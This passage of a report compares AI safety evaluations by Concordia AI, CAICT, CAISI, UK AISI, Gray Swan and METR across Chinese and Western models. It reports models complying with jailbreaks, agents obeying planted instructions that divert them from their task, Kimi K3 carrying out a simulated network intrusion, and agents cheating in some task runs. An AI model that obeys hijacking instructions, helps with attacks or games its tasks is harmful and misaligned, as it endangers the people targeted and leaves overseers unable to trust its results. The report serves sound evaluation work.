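| SOSBench-Chem (harmful chemistry questions) | 30% refused more than 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
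| MASK (honesty) | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for resisting jailbreaks. The two biology tests gave very different results. A refusal rate depends heavily on which questions the testers chose, so any single rate should be read with caution. Open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones overall, but notably less safe on biological risks.

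In its first-quarter report, published in May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that a developer can collect thousands of requests for help with weapons and train a model to refuse them, but there is no comparable list of requests that lead to loss of control. Tests for loss of control are also weaker. Concordia AI treats honesty as an early warning sign, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions, but a model could pass an honesty test and still act against its developer's wishes during a long task.

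In August, Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The index also rises with capability, so it could go up even though misuse safeguards had improved. But Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, so some of the rise may come from new tests or a new way of scoring. The trends for each family of models date from 2025, before DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, and may no longer hold.

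Concordia AI works with Zhipu, so it isn't fully independent of the companies in this field. But it named two American model families as the safest, which suggests that this tie didn't make it lenient towards Chinese developers.

### Tests by a Chinese state institute

In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published tests of 15 coding models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). AI Safety in China reported that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

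CAICT leaves most of the models' names out of its results, which makes them much less useful for comparing companies. But only four models were rated below medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. We can't draw a similar conclusion about DeepSeek or Zhipu, because all of either company's models could have been among those four.

ChinAI also describes a test of DeepSeek's R1 that CAICT ran with Ant Group. In 6% of cases, R1's written reasoning included content in sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of content risk. A filter that checks only the final answer could miss such content. CAICT also reported that another Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to induce it. Researchers at Peking University found that certain inputs could make R1 reason without stopping, which would waste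 computing power but wouldn't make the model more dangerous.

In February 2026 CAICT released a much broader benchmark. The original one covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications. Version 2.0 adds three subjects, as set out in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*:

- **Frontier safety**, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.
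- **Scenario safety**, for particular industries such as energy, finance and transport.
- **Agent safety**, for agents and the platforms that run them.

CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on devices such as phones. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. That failure matters more as companies sell agents instead of chatbots.

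The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI couldn't tell when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks. Companies have to register for the tests, so a company that expects a bad result can stay away. CAICT gives participants certificates, so companies have a reason to register, but also to submit a model that is likely to pass.

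### American and British government tests

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It now has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing.

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their task.

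The American government presented these results as a national victory. In NIST's announcement, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, credited President Trump's AI policy and said "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Political enthusiasm can't explain a gap as large as the one between 94% and 8%, but politics may influence what CAISI chooses to test. For instance, it measures how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, but not those of other governments.

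In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time. Kimi scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, above GPT-5's 91.8%, but only 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On the test of party talking points, it agreed with about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. Testing only in English would have made the model look much less censored than it was, so the other results here may also depend on the language used.

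CAISI combines results from many tasks into a single score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower-scoring model solves it half the time, the higher-scoring one should solve it about 91% of the time. On this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

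Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI called its safeguards and security "mixed". NIST (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it has tested.

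The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench measured how far each model got towards a working attack when given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

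| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, out of 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3's single success matters more than its average because it shows that a publicly downloadable model can attack a small, weakly defended company network without human help, once it has been let in. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route open.

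UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks. Moonshot's later curbs on hacking don't apply to copies that people have already downloaded.

### Whether Chinese and Western models faced the same tests

Concordia AI's monitor comes closest to a fair comparison, because it scores models from all 15 developers on the same scales. The 15 models CAICT tested were all Chinese, so its results can't show whether Chinese models are riskier than Western ones.

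UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 and the American models the same hacking tasks. They switched off the filters that American companies build around their closed models, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This was a sensible way to compare abilities, since Kimi's own safeguards weren't limiting it either. But the public versions of the American models have those filters on, and the test doesn't show how often the filters would have stopped the same attacks.

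The institutes were also able to run fewer tests on Kimi K3 than on the other models because of how Moonshot hosted it. They based its overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is less certain than the other models' scores, which are based on many more tasks.

Many of these benchmarks are public, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its questions private to prevent this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past each of 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, which is more relevant to loss of control than refusal rates. Gemini 4 Neon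 cheated in 8% of runs.

### What only the labs can show

Outsiders can't test anything from Safe Superintelligence. They can test ByteDance's strongest models only through the company's own service, and ByteDance can change the models or cut off access. Even when a lab releases everything, testing the finished model doesn't show how well the lab protects its systems from theft, whether its safety staff can stop a launch, or how much of its research is already done by AI.

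Some American companies let testers see more. For work described in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR had access to internal models and non-public information at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR evaluated one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before release, and reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks of automating AI research. Such access is the best way for outsiders to learn about recursive self-improvement, but it depends on the companies' cooperation.

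Outside test results can also come too late to affect a model's launch. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot had opened the model to the public. Moonshot planned to release the parameters on 27 July, so it had little time to reconsider that step.

If Liang keeps his reported promise to release the models that DeepSeek uses internally, outside tests of its latest release will show fairly well what the lab can do. Tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models understate those labs' abilities, because both hold back stronger models.
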